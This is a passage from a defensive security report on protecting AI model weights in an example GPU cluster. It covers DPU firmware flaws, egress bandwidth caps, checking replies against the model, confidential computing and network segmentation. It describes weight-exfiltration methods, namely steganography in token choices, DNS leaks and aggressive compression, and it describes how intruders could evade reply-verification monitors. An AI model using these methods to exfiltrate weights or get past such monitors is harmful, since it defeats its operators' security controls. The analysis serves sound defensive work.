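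CISA rates exploitation of CVE-2025-23350 as "none", meaning no known attacks and no public demonstration, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026). The flaw is also not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. NVIDIA found CVE-2026-65094 itself, and Cyber Security News reports that no exploitation was known when the flaw became public. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because most monitoring runs on the host or the DPU, and neither is well placed to detect an intruder in the card's firmware.

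### Does zero-trust mode help?

Zero-trust mode probably leaves a card exposed to all three flaws, because it restricts administrative operations but not the ordinary device commands and requests to emulated devices that the host needs to use the network. Neither NVIDIA's entries for the two command flaws nor the Cyber Security News report on the third mentions the card's modes.

The mode may help indirectly by stopping the host from changing most of the card's settings. If the operator has set the number of virtual functions to zero, an intruder with root should not be able to create one. However, NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* describes a fault in which some BlueField-3 cards did not apply three of their defaults after a firmware upgrade. Two of these defaults matter for security. One sets the number of virtual functions to zero, and the other hides one of the card's devices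 from the host. Operators should therefore check these settings on the card after every upgrade.

One earlier flaw was probably a failure of zero-trust mode itself. *CVE-2023-25519* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, repeats NVIDIA's description of a "restricted host" that could gain privileges it should not have, and NVIDIA's tool reports a host in zero-trust mode as "restricted". CISA again found no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-25519* (2023).

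The management interfaces have had flaws too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) describes an authorisation error that let someone with local access change a BlueField's configuration. NVD's *CVE-2024-0106* (2024), from NIST's vulnerability database, describes a failure to handle insufficient privileges correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) has the lowest score in the table, partly because the attacker must already have high privileges. The entry does not specify whether root on the host is enough. If it is, the low score understates the risk here, because an intruder on a compromised host already has root.

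### What a captured DPU gives an intruder

Suppose an intruder takes over the DPU, including its Linux system, on one of the example cluster's research hosts. They can delete the rules that limit the host, and if nothing else filters the front-end network, they can try to connect to the other 1,029 machines. They can also send the operator false logs and report that the old policy is still active.

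The DPU also carries all of the host's front-end traffic, so the intruder can record, block or redirect it. Mutual TLS between the programs at each end still protects the contents, unless the DPU does the encryption and holds the keys. An intruder with root on the host probably has the programs' keys anyway.

An intruder who captures the DPU can gain more access to memory if they started in a virtual machine than if they had root on the host, because root can already read all of the host's main memory. For a user in one virtual machine, a flaw in the DPU could be a way around the hypervisor. If the operator has relaxed the server's IOMMU for Argus, the captured DPU can read all of the server's main memory, including other customers' virtual machines, though memory encryption would protect the contents of confidential virtual machines. Weights in GPU memory may also be at risk through GPUDirect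 RDMA if the host has opened that memory to the DPU.

An intruder who takes over the DPU also gains access to the operator's control network, because the card has an out-of-band port and credentials for the DPU cluster. If the operator has not segmented the management network, the intruder can try to connect to the other 999 DPUs, their BMCs and the central controller. The sample installation in which cards fetch their rules over unauthenticated TCP would be especially dangerous, since the database cannot reliably restrict each card to its own host's rules.

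An intruder can also hide on the DPU because, as with the BMC, wiping the host's disk and reinstalling its operating system leaves the DPU unchanged. If the DPU presents remote storage to the host as a local drive, the intruder can alter files as the host reads them and so take over the new system too. Incident response therefore has to include the DPU, and the operator should reinstall the DPU's software through a path that the DPU does not control.

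### Capture of the central controller

An intruder who takes over one DPU can change the rules for one host, but the controller sets the rules for all 1,000 GPU hosts in the example cluster and, in NVIDIA's design, also installs the DPUs' software. An intruder who took over the controller would not need a flaw in any DPU, because the DPUs would accept the new rules as genuine. A check of the DPUs' software would find nothing wrong.

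The controller should be harder to reach than a DPU, because hosts have no direct connection to it. But an intruder who takes over a DPU gains a connection and can then attack the controller. Controllers also have flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026), published by Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes a flaw in the web interface of NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which manages InfiniBand fabrics. The flaw could let an attacker execute code, and its severity score is 8.8. The description refers to an authenticated user, but the score is based on an attacker with no privileges, so operators should plan for the worse case. UFM does not set DPU policy, but a DPU controller has a similar job and similar exposure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) also lists UFM among the products affected that August.

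An operator can limit the damage by making policy changes slow and visible. If a separate system requires two administrators to approve each change and releases it to 50 hosts an hour, a malicious policy would take 20 hours to reach all 1,000 hosts. That leaves time to notice it, provided the intruder cannot also change the release system. These controls also delay urgent legitimate changes, so the operator might exempt rules that only remove access.

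### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot is the usual defense against tampered firmware. When the card starts, each piece of software checks the manufacturer's signature on the next before running it, so an intruder cannot simply install modified firmware. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Firmware Release Notes* also describe support for customer-signed programs on the card's data-path accelerator, a set of small processors that handle packets.

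Secure boot would not stop an attack through the July flaws, because the intruder would take over genuine firmware after it had started. Restarting the card should remove code that exists only in memory, but an intruder who still controls the host can repeat the attack. Old firmware still has valid signatures, so the card also has to refuse downgrades to versions with known flaws.

Attestation lets the operator check a card remotely. The card sends measurements of its firmware, normally cryptographic hashes, signed with a key that only it should hold. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* describe measurements that follow SPDM, an industry standard for this exchange. Attestation is good at finding outdated or altered firmware. It is much weaker against code that an intruder adds while the card is running, because a measurement of the original firmware would still match.

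Attestation is most useful when access depends on it. The weight store in the example cluster could refuse any inference host whose DPU does not report patched firmware. This would have kept the production model off hosts exposed to the July flaws and would give operators a strong incentive to install updates.

### Giving the host less to attack

An operator can also switch off features that the host does not need. An inference host that runs without virtual machines usually needs no virtual functions or emulated network cards. If the DPU presents none, an attacker cannot use the documented routes to either of the July flaws. NVIDIA's firmware notes also list settings that disable individual management interfaces and firmware updates over PCIe and SMBus. Using these settings could make maintenance harder, because the server's BMC may use the same interfaces to manage the card.

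The basic command interface is harder to remove. Meta reduced it on its own card, fbnic, whose firmware accepts fewer than ten types of command while the server is running. Gupta and colleagues argue that this leaves less firmware to attack. However, Meta did this by letting the host's driver program most of the hardware directly. A DPU that must restrain a hostile host cannot give the host that much control, so its designers would need another way to simplify the interface.

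S-NIC (2024), a research design for programmable network cards, limits what an intruder gains after breaking into one program on the card. Its hardware reserves memory, accelerators and internal bandwidth for each network function (a program such as a firewall or router), and blocks other functions and the card's management system from accessing them. On a DPU built this way, an intruder who took over the program behind an emulated network card could not use it to read or change the firewall's memory. S-NIC would not prevent the original break-in, and it would help much less if the flaw were in the hardware or firmware that keeps the functions apart. It also requires a new chip, so operators cannot add it to existing cards.

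### How fast operators can patch

NVIDIA released fixes for the two command flaws more than nine months before it disclosed them. The official entries list firmware 39.8002 as the first corrected version in one long-term support series, and NVIDIA (2025) released that version for BlueField-3 on 18 September 2025. The release notes described the changes only as "security hardening" and reliability improvements.

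This approach protected operators who install every update. But operators who weigh each update against the risk of breaking a training job had little reason to hurry, while a skilled attacker could have compared the old and new firmware to look for the flaw. Secondary databases can also be confusing. Positive Technologies' entry reported no information about a corrected version, although NVIDIA's entry listed several corrected versions.

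Buyers who get their updates from a server manufacturer may wait longer. In Dell's 2026 series of advisories, *DSA-2026-119* covers flaws from an NVIDIA bulletin of September 2025, and *DSA-2026-121* covers the October 2025 management flaw. These flaws predate the July ones, but the delay suggests that operators should follow NVIDIA's bulletins directly.

Operators can update even a very large fleet quickly. Gupta and colleagues report that Meta cut firmware rollouts from about 60 days to under four weeks by updating one card at a time and moving workloads off only the servers that share that card. Before that, Meta had waited 52 weeks for a vendor to fix one serious fault. Most AI developers cannot make their own network cards to avoid such delays, but they can copy Meta's practice of automatically testing each combination of firmware, driver and kernel.

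The example cluster would have about 9,000 cards to update, with one DPU and eight fabric adapters in each GPU host. The operator can update the 320 inference hosts in turn, but the 600 training hosts work on one job. If updating them all at once takes an hour, the job loses 4,800 GPU-hours. With enough spare hosts, the operator could instead update each training host when a fault takes it out of the job, although the hosts that fail least often would then wait longest for the update. Even prompt patching of every card would only fix flaws that the vendor has found.

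### A second check at the switch

The best protection against an unknown flaw in the DPU is a rule enforced on the front-end switch that connects to it. The switch can apply its own list of permitted destinations, and an intruder who controls the host and the DPU still does not control the switch. If the switch permits only the 22 machines that an inference host in the example cluster needs (the gateway, the storage servers and the telemetry collector), an intruder who captures the DPU can reach 22 machines instead of 1,029. The switch should also reject packets whose source address does not belong to the port they arrive on, so that the intruder cannot pose as another host.

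The switch's rules are coarser than the DPU's, and changing them every time a host loads its weights would add work and risk. The switch might therefore leave the storage path open after the DPU should have closed it, so the gateway at the storage servers must refuse late requests. The switch's rules can stay simple and change rarely, which makes them easier to verify than the DPU's software.

Virtual networks complicate this arrangement. Many DPUs wrap each packet inside another one addressed to the destination's DPU, and a switch that reads only the outer addresses cannot identify the connection inside. It can still restrict which DPUs exchange wrapped packets, so the operator could block all such traffic between research hosts and inference hosts. This works less well if hosts change roles often, because someone has to update the switches each time.

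The second check also has to be independent in practice. If the same controller programs the DPUs and the switches, an intruder who captures it can remove both sets of rules. Separate controllers with separate administrator accounts avoid this, and a switch from another vendor reduces the chance that one flaw affects both devices. The management network also needs switch rules that let each DPU reach its controller but not the other DPUs. Otherwise, an intruder who has captured one DPU could use its out-of-band port to bypass the front-end switch.

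## Can the network keep weights from leaving a host that already holds them?

An intruder with root on one of the example cluster's 320 inference hosts already has the full model. The operator can still control egress by restricting where the host sends data and how fast, and by checking whether its replies came from the model. Confidential computing is instead meant to stop root from reading the weights.

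### What an allowlist leaves open

A destination allowlist denies outgoing traffic by default, so a host can send data only to named addresses. Under the example policy, these are the AI gateway, the telemetry collector and, briefly, the storage servers. The intruder therefore cannot copy the model directly to a rented server, which is probably what most thieves would try first.

An allowlist fails if the intruder can also use a permitted destination. For example, if the operator permits a cloud provider's storage service, the intruder can upload the weights to their own account with that provider. Databricks' *data exfiltration protection*, a page of vendor documentation, therefore recommends restricting which storage accounts a workload can reach. It also warns that network controls only close unauthorised paths, so operators need other controls on what people and programs do with data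 they are allowed to access. DNS lookups are another common leak. If a host may look up any internet name, an intruder can put stolen data in names under a domain they control, and the queries will reach their name server.

An inference service can also leak weights through its replies to customers, which no allowlist can prevent because the gateway has to forward them. An intruder can open an ordinary customer account and send requests, and the compromised host puts pieces of the model in the replies. Long strings of numbers would be easy to catch, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explains why simple filters are not enough. At many points in a reply, the model has several plausible next tokens, and the intruder can hide data in the choice between them, a technique called steganography. For example, one word can stand for a 0 and a synonym for a 1, and the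 text still reads normally.

### The arithmetic of a bandwidth cap

Since the operator cannot close this channel, the next option is to make it slow. Model weights are far larger than most things that intruders steal, and the calculation is simple:

time to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate

The example model's weights take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them out takes 20 seconds at 400 Gb/s, a realistic speed for a fast data-centre connection, and about 93 days at 1 Mb/s.

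The cap has to apply to the hosts' combined outbound traffic, because capping each host separately can lose most of this benefit. The inference hosts all run the same software, so an intruder who can take over one may well be able to take over the rest. If all 320 are compromised and each may send 1 Mb/s, the intruder can send a different slice of the model from each and have all of it in about seven hours.

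Greenblatt proposed a strict version of this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). The operator would limit the total amount of data that the inference servers upload, so that even an attacker who controlled all of them could not get the model out. The limit is relatively simple to enforce. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

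### Fitting a cap to a working service

The cap cannot be lower than the traffic that customers pay for. Suppose each inference host generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, at 4 bytes of text per token. Each host then sends 160 kb/s, and the 320 hosts together send 51 Mb/s. This is a tiny fraction of their connections' capacity, but a total cap at that level would still let 1 TB out in under two days.

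To go that fast, the intruder would have to replace every customer's reply with stolen data, and customers would notice at once. A careful intruder would hide data in only part of each reply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates how many days this would take by dividing the size of the weights by the product of the data each user receives per day, the number of accounts the intruder controls, and the fraction of each reply that can hide data. The paper puts that fraction at 10% at most, based on about 5 hidden bits per word.

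Its estimates are for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and an attacker with 200,000 accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the formula gives 6,000 days to extract the uncompressed weights. Adding one image per account per day cuts this to 118 days, and also adding half an hour of audio cuts it to six days. Caps are therefore much more useful for a text service than for one that also produces images and speech. The paper suggests separating the language model's servers from the systems that assemble and send the final output, so that the hosts with the weights need to send only text.

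Demand also varies, so a cap high enough for the busiest hour leaves spare capacity that an intruder could use at night. The gateway can reduce this spare capacity by releasing a reply only if it matches a logged request and by limiting how much data each account receives.

Caps protect best where the weights are much larger than the legitimate output, as in training. If the storage servers are inside the same boundary as the training hosts, a training job needs to send out little except logs and measurements. If the 600 training hosts shared a total of 1 Mb/s, an intruder would need 93 days to send out the weights and about 21 months to send out the full 7 TB of training state. The finished model would also take 93 days to cross the boundary to the inference hosts, so it needs a separate route with its own approval.

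### Compression on both sides

The size in the formula is the amount of data the intruder sends, which can be much smaller than the file on the host. Engineers who compress models for everyday use need them to run quickly afterwards, and usually stop at about a quarter of the 16-bit size. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with more training.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports a test of compression on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared table, and repeated the process on the remaining error. They then restored the model and trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. The weights shrank from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and the model's score on a broad multiple-choice test fell only from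 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper reports 16-fold compression, but these figures give nearly 14-fold.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although the researchers retrained it on much less data. The paper suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress 160-fold, but the researchers based this only on how closely the restored weights matched the originals and did not run full evaluations. All these ratios are relative to 16-bit weights. If the operator already serves the model at 4 bits, a thief who reaches 1.15 bits shrinks it only 3.5-fold further. Even so, an operator setting a cap should assume that a thief can shrink 16-bit weights at least tenfold.

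Defenders can also compress the model's replies. Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to predict each token of a reply, so that likely tokens took up very few bits. With add-ons trained on particular topics, chat text shrank to about 10% of the size of its raw tokens, or under 2 bits per token. The example cluster could then send all its replies at about 2.7 Mb/s, and a machine outside the boundary would turn them back into text. An intruder who controls the compression software on the host gains no bandwidth, because the cap applies to all bits regardless of what they represent. The main practical difficulty is that both machines must compute exactly the same predictions, and tiny numerical differences between them can garble the rest of a message.

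The table compares the time to remove the example model at different total rates, assuming the intruder uses the whole allowance.

| Total outgoing rate | Where it comes from | 1 TB | After 14-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | One uncapped connection | 20 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 320 Mb/s | 320 hosts at 1 Mb/s each | 7 hours | 30 minutes |
| 51 Mb/s | All replies, as plain text | 1.8 days | 3 hours |
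| 2.7 Mb/s | All replies, compressed | 34 days | 2.4 days |
| 1 Mb/s | The training hosts' shared cap | 93 days | 7 days |

If the operator of the inference service compresses the replies and the intruder compresses the weights, the theft takes 2.4 days, not much longer than with no compression.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme way to save bandwidth. The strong model stays inside the boundary and sends only yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the reply. With ten such answers, the weaker model solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had previously solved on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These results overstate how well the method works, because the strong model was given the correct solutions. Much of the gain also came from the weaker model rechecking its own work. On school mathematics, it solved 23%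 of these problems with the strong model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. Few customers would accept the weaker model's replies in place of the strong model's.

Changing the weights themselves helps only a little. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that training a model to resist compression made it 3% to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark in each copy could show which server a stolen model came from, but it does not slow the theft. The paper's watermark survived further training, but the paper does not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

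### Checking replies against the model

The operator can also reduce how much data an attacker can hide in the model's replies. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, but a number called the seed fixes those random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes logging the seed with each request and reply. A trusted server reruns a random sample of the requests with the same model and seeds, and looks for tokens that differ from the logged replies.

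Honest replies also contain some differences, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently on each run. Most occur where the two leading candidates were almost tied, and an intruder can hide data at those points. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper estimates that less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry stolen data. With a 1 TB model and a terabyte of traffic a day, this would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

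Turning these differences into a usable alarm is harder. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that goes off at the first token that the earlier paper's rule classifies as dangerous. It went off on nearly every stream of honest replies and completely missed one of the two attack types. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the traffic and software stay as they were during calibration. It caught an intruder who did not know the seeds after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model.

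An intruder with root on the host would probably know the seeds, because the software that uses them runs there. The intruder can change tokens only where the candidates are nearly tied. On one of the four models, an attack that hid 0.03 bits per token went undetected throughout a 250-reply test. If all 320 hosts leaked at that rate, removing 1 TB would take more than five years, or about four and a half months after 14-fold compression. The method might well detect the attack over that time. But a single host could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about two seconds, so the checks protect weights much better than small secrets. The checking server also needs strong isolation, because it has its own copy of the model.

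### The cap in the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI systems from the most capable state attackers, requires a hardware-enforced cap on bandwidth out of each Weight Enclave, the isolated subnetwork that holds every system with direct access to protected weights. Because the cap is enforced in hardware, it still holds if an attack goes undetected. The requirement is part of *Prevent Exfiltration*, the SL5 version of control SC-7(10) in NIST's general catalogue of security controls. NIST's version requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test their defences at regular intervals. Under SL5, operators must also monitor traffic and look for steganography.

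The control is meant for models that are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it calls for alternative controls where they are not. The example inference service does not meet this condition, because it sends out about 550 GB of text a day, more than half the size of its model. Each operator sets the limit based on the size of the model and the expected attackers. The control does not mention compressed weights, but an operator who calculates with the full 1 TB could overestimate the time available more than tenfold.

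Operators can also save bandwidth by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or by processing results there and sending out only a summary. They can remove a model's "thinking" tokens, the reasoning it writes before its answer, from the output. If four-fifths of the tokens are reasoning that users never see, this alone allows a cap one-fifth as high. For research, a model inside the enclave can send out a high-level plan, and less capable models outside can carry out the experiment.

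The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* requires anything too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. That would work for a finished model, which needs to move only once. The requirement might make training across several sites impossible, and the overview mentions exchanging training updates daily on physical media only as a speculative alternative. The wider SL5 network has no connection to outside networks and is meant for training and internal use, so the standard does not solve the problem of a public inference service.

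### What Anthropic has published

Of the AI developers whose publications are discussed here, Anthropic gives the most detailed public account of egress caps. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on the rate at which data leaves the environments where the company keeps its weights. Anthropic considered most of its other new measures established good practice, but called this one more unusual and experimental.

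As of May 2025, the main benefit of Anthropic's limits on outbound data was that they had forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intrusions. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker who had compromised much of its network would still find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected. It also saw them as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It gave no figures for the limits.

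Little later information is available. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have significant gaps.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes work related to egress caps, though it does not mention the caps themselves. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether production outputs come from a specific set of weights, and had begun signing all its internal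 token traffic, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. This suggests that Anthropic is combining limits on the channel with checks on its contents, but nothing public shows how long a theft would take under its current caps.

### Where to enforce the cap

An intruder with root access can disable a cap on outbound traffic in the host's own software. The alternatives differ in whose traffic they limit and how the intruder could get around them.

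| Location | What it limits | How an intruder could exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DPU | One host's front-end traffic, with a separate limit for each destination | Take over the card or its controller, or use many hosts at once |
| Segment boundary | All traffic through the segment's firewall or gateway | Take over that device or its management system |
| Dedicated hardware | All traffic on one physical link | Tamper with the equipment, or find another way out |

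Rate caps work best when both the DPU and the boundary enforce them. If only the boundary has a cap, one compromised host can use whatever part of the 51 Mb/s the other 319 leave free. If the host's DPU also limits it to its normal 160 kb/s, removing 1 TB takes about 19 months, or six weeks if the data is compressed 14-fold. The boundary cap still limits the total rate if the intruder takes over many hosts or exploits a flaw in the DPUs.

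The DPU's limit on outgoing traffic has to depend on the destination. A host that downloads data also sends acknowledgements, so a strict limit on everything it sends would slow the loading of its weights. A looser limit on traffic to the storage servers avoids this, and is fairly safe as long as those servers are inside the capped boundary and cannot forward data past it.

Dedicated hardware is the hardest to bypass remotely, particularly if nobody can change its speed over the network. However, ordinary equipment may be too fast. Even an old 10 Mb/s Ethernet link would let 1 TB out in nine days, whereas a serial cable at 115 kb/s would take more than two years. When demand grows, someone has to visit the site and change the equipment, so a fixed limit suits a training segment much better than a public service whose traffic might double in a month.

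Each of these caps covers only the paths it is on. An intruder could send the weights over the GPU fabric to a host with a faster connection, or through a BMC to the management network. The operator has to find every route out of the segment and either close it or count it towards the total.

### Keeping the weights encrypted from the host

Confidential computing changes the problem, because root on the host no longer gives an intruder the weights. In the usual arrangement, it works like this:

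1. The weights reach the host encrypted.
2. The model server runs in a confidential virtual machine.
3. The processor and GPU produce signed evidence of their identity and settings, and of the software in the virtual machine.
4. A key service elsewhere checks the evidence and releases the decryption key only to that virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU through a shared area of memory. The GPU decrypts them and blocks the host from reading its own memory.

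An intruder with root on the host can still shut the service down or copy the encrypted data, but should not be able to read the weights.

The slowdown comes mostly from moving data. On an NVIDIA B300, Yin and Wang measured almost no slowdown in the GPU's calculations, but a single program's transfers from the host to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB/s. Serving throughput fell by 13% to 27%, equivalent to losing 42 to 86 of the example cluster's inference hosts. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one type of test. Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, and both researchers work for Phala, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% on a different Blackwell server, which suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on the workload and software.

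A confidential virtual machine does not protect the weights from an intruder who exploits a flaw in the model server through a malicious prompt. The intruder is then inside the virtual machine, where the software can use the weights, so egress controls are still necessary. Memory encryption also interferes with monitors like Argus.

The hardware protections are incomplete too. According to the *Security Architecture Overview*, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the CPU's protected environment, so a flaw in the CPU could expose the GPU. Commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attacks. Current accelerators also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. Researchers have designed systems that do not rely on trusting the CPU, but hardware features like these take years to develop, and the overview urges AI developers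 to approach chip vendors early.

On servers with several GPUs, the trust gap around Fabric Manager remains. Yin and Wang also did not test confidential computing with RDMA between hosts, which large training jobs need. For now, confidential computing seems most practical for inference on a single server, which is also where bandwidth caps are weakest.

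## How much does segmentation contain real intruders?

Published studies suggest that segmentation sharply reduces what an intruder can reach directly, but has much less effect on what they can reach in two or three steps. An operator can block 99% of the connections on a network and still leave an intruder a short route to the weights, so to judge containment, the operator has to trace the remaining routes, including those that pass through several machines.

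### Mapping an intruder's routes

Security researchers map these routes with an attack graph. Each machine and account is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that an intruder who controls A can take control of B. If A and B are both machines, the network must allow a connection from A to B, and the intruder needs either a flaw to exploit or a credential that works on B. Arrows also run from each machine to the accounts whose credentials are on it, and from each account to the machines it can administer.

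An arrow disappears if a firewall rule blocks the connection, a patch fixes the flaw, or the credential is narrowed so that it no longer works on B. The blast radius is every point an attacker can reach from the first compromised machine by following the remaining arrows, weighted by value. For theft, 320 copies of a model are worth hardly more than one, so the main question is whether the blast radius contains a complete copy. The number of machines matters more for sabotage.

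Suppose an intruder has root on one of the example cluster's research hosts. The table counts the machines that this host can connect to over the front-end network. Two of the 20 storage servers are gateways to the other 18, and the job scheduler runs on one of the ten management servers.

| Design | Machines in direct reach | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 1,029 | Every other machine |
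| One segment per function | 82 | 79 research hosts, two storage gateways and the scheduler |
| Microsegmentation | 3 | Two storage gateways and the scheduler |

These are upper limits, because the intruder still needs a flaw or a credential for each machine. Suppose the intruder has an independent 1% chance of taking over each machine they can connect to. On the flat network, they can connect to 350 machines that either hold the whole model or control machines that do (320 inference hosts, 20 storage servers and ten management servers), so they have a 97% chance of taking over at least one. With either kind of segmentation, they can connect directly to only three such machines, and the chance falls to 3%.

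By this measure, the coarse boundary provides nearly all the protection, since the 79 machines that microsegmentation removes are research hosts that hold no weights. Removing them still helps, because a neighbouring host may hold a colleague's storage credentials.

The intruder's reach in a second step depends almost entirely on the three remaining services. A gateway connects to the other 18 storage servers, and the scheduler can start jobs on all 999 other GPU hosts.

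| What the intruder takes over | Machines in reach after two steps | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three services | 3 | None |
| One storage gateway | 21 | The stored model and its checkpoints |
| The scheduler | 1,002 | The 320 inference hosts |
| All three services | 1,020 | Both |

The microsegmented network therefore contains the intruder very well until they compromise the scheduler, after which it hardly contains them at all. A separate scheduler for the research hosts would help a lot. If it could start jobs only on those hosts, an intruder who compromised it could reach 82 machines instead of 1,002, and none of the newly reachable machines would hold the model.

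### When several barriers fail together

Operators often hope that several imperfect barriers will add up to a strong one. Suppose an intruder on the research host has to get past the storage gateway, then the storage service's permission check, then a key service that decrypts the checkpoints. If the intruder has a 30% chance of passing each barrier, and the chances are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

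Suppose one administrator's credential is valid at all three barriers, and the intruder has a 30% chance of stealing it. The credential gets them past every barrier, so the overall chance is back to at least 30%. Even if the intruder finds such a credential in only a tenth of intrusions, and otherwise faces three independent barriers, the overall chance is about 12%, more than four times the original figure.

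Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on the 97% estimate for the flat network, making it too high. The 320 inference hosts run the same software, so they give the intruder something much closer to one chance of getting in than to 320 separate ones.

Barriers also protect less when an intruder can try repeatedly. An intruder with a 0.3 chance of passing a barrier on each try has a 97% chance of passing it within ten tries, if the tries are independent and nobody notices the failures. The number of tries an intruder gets depends on detection, which is hard to represent in a graph.

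### Evidence from company networks

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), all at Microsoft, measured how far stolen credentials can take an intruder inside a large organisation. They describe an "identity snowball" attack, in which the intruder takes over a machine, uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over more machines, and repeats the process. They built an attack graph covering 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts from eight and a half days of records from 2007.

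Of 1,000 machines picked at random from those that people had logged in to, 981 gave an intruder a way to take over more than 1,000 others. Even if every credential disappeared right after login, an intruder starting from a typical machine could take over more than 700 others within a day.

The researchers' software proposed changes in ten rounds, and they accepted those that would not stop people from doing their work. The first round produced 78 changes, most of them to automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. These cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds the number had fallen 96%, to 41. Choosing changes by simple rules worked much less well. One such rule, which restricted many of the most powerful accounts to a single machine each, left 776 dangerous starting points.

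The researchers got these figures by recalculating the graph. They did not attack the organisation or test the altered network. The graph also leaves out firewalls, which would have blocked some of the routes. The finding about scripts is probably the most useful for an AI cluster, because few people log in to each host, but schedulers, monitoring tools and update systems have accounts that work nearly everywhere.

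In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack on a large company's internal network. SpecterOps (2025), a vendor paper, describes a more recent attack by the criminal group Storm-0501. The group repeatedly stole credentials and moved between machines until it had full control of the victim's Windows domain. It then took over the cloud systems by exploiting weaknesses in the accounts that synchronise the internal network with the cloud. SpecterOps argues that ordinary tools for managing privileged accounts could not have stopped this. The company sells software for finding such attack routes, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the route is very similar to the one in the 2009 study.

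The closest equivalent for network rules is *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021). It compared the networks of a university and a life-care organisation under their real microsegmentation rules with versions that had no internal restrictions. One of the four authors works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation software, so this is partly a vendor's study.

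| Measure | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Fall in the average number of machines each one can contact directly | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in the number of pairs connected by any route, direct or indirect | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Average number of steps between connected machines, up from 1 | 2.14 | 2.17 |

Microsegmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections, but at the university, nearly every machine could still reach nearly every other one indirectly. As in the example cluster, this is because a few shared services, such as the login directory, backup and name lookup, connect to almost everything. The university had more of these services, and its indirect reach fell less.

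The figures for indirect reach are a worst case, because they assume an intruder can take over every machine on the route. For the university, Basta and colleagues had a scan of the machines' known flaws, which let them count only routes an intruder could exploit. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack routes by 99.7% and doubled their average length from five steps to ten. But the easiest routes still took two steps, and each machine's estimated risk of compromise fell by only 20% on average. The paper's main claim of a 60% to 90% improvement therefore depends heavily on the choice of measures.

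The extra steps are still worth having if each one slows the intruder and might set off an alarm. Neither study measured this, because neither involved an attacker. Basta and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to quantify microsegmentation, which timed attackers in a simulated network. They object that the result depended on the attackers' skill. The criticism is fair, but a defender who needs an hour to respond to an alarm still needs to know whether an intruder takes ten minutes or two days. Researchers have been slow to measure this. In August 2026, *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* still cited the 2021 study for its comparison of flat and segmented networks.

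For *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), NIST and 24 companies that supplied the products built 19 example systems, the largest set of public zero-trust demonstrations. The tests checked whether each system allowed and refused the right requests in scenarios the testers had chosen. The results are good evidence that commercial products can enforce zero-trust rules together, but the tests did not measure how far a skilled intruder would get, and the vendors helped to set up their own products.

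### AI attackers on simulated networks

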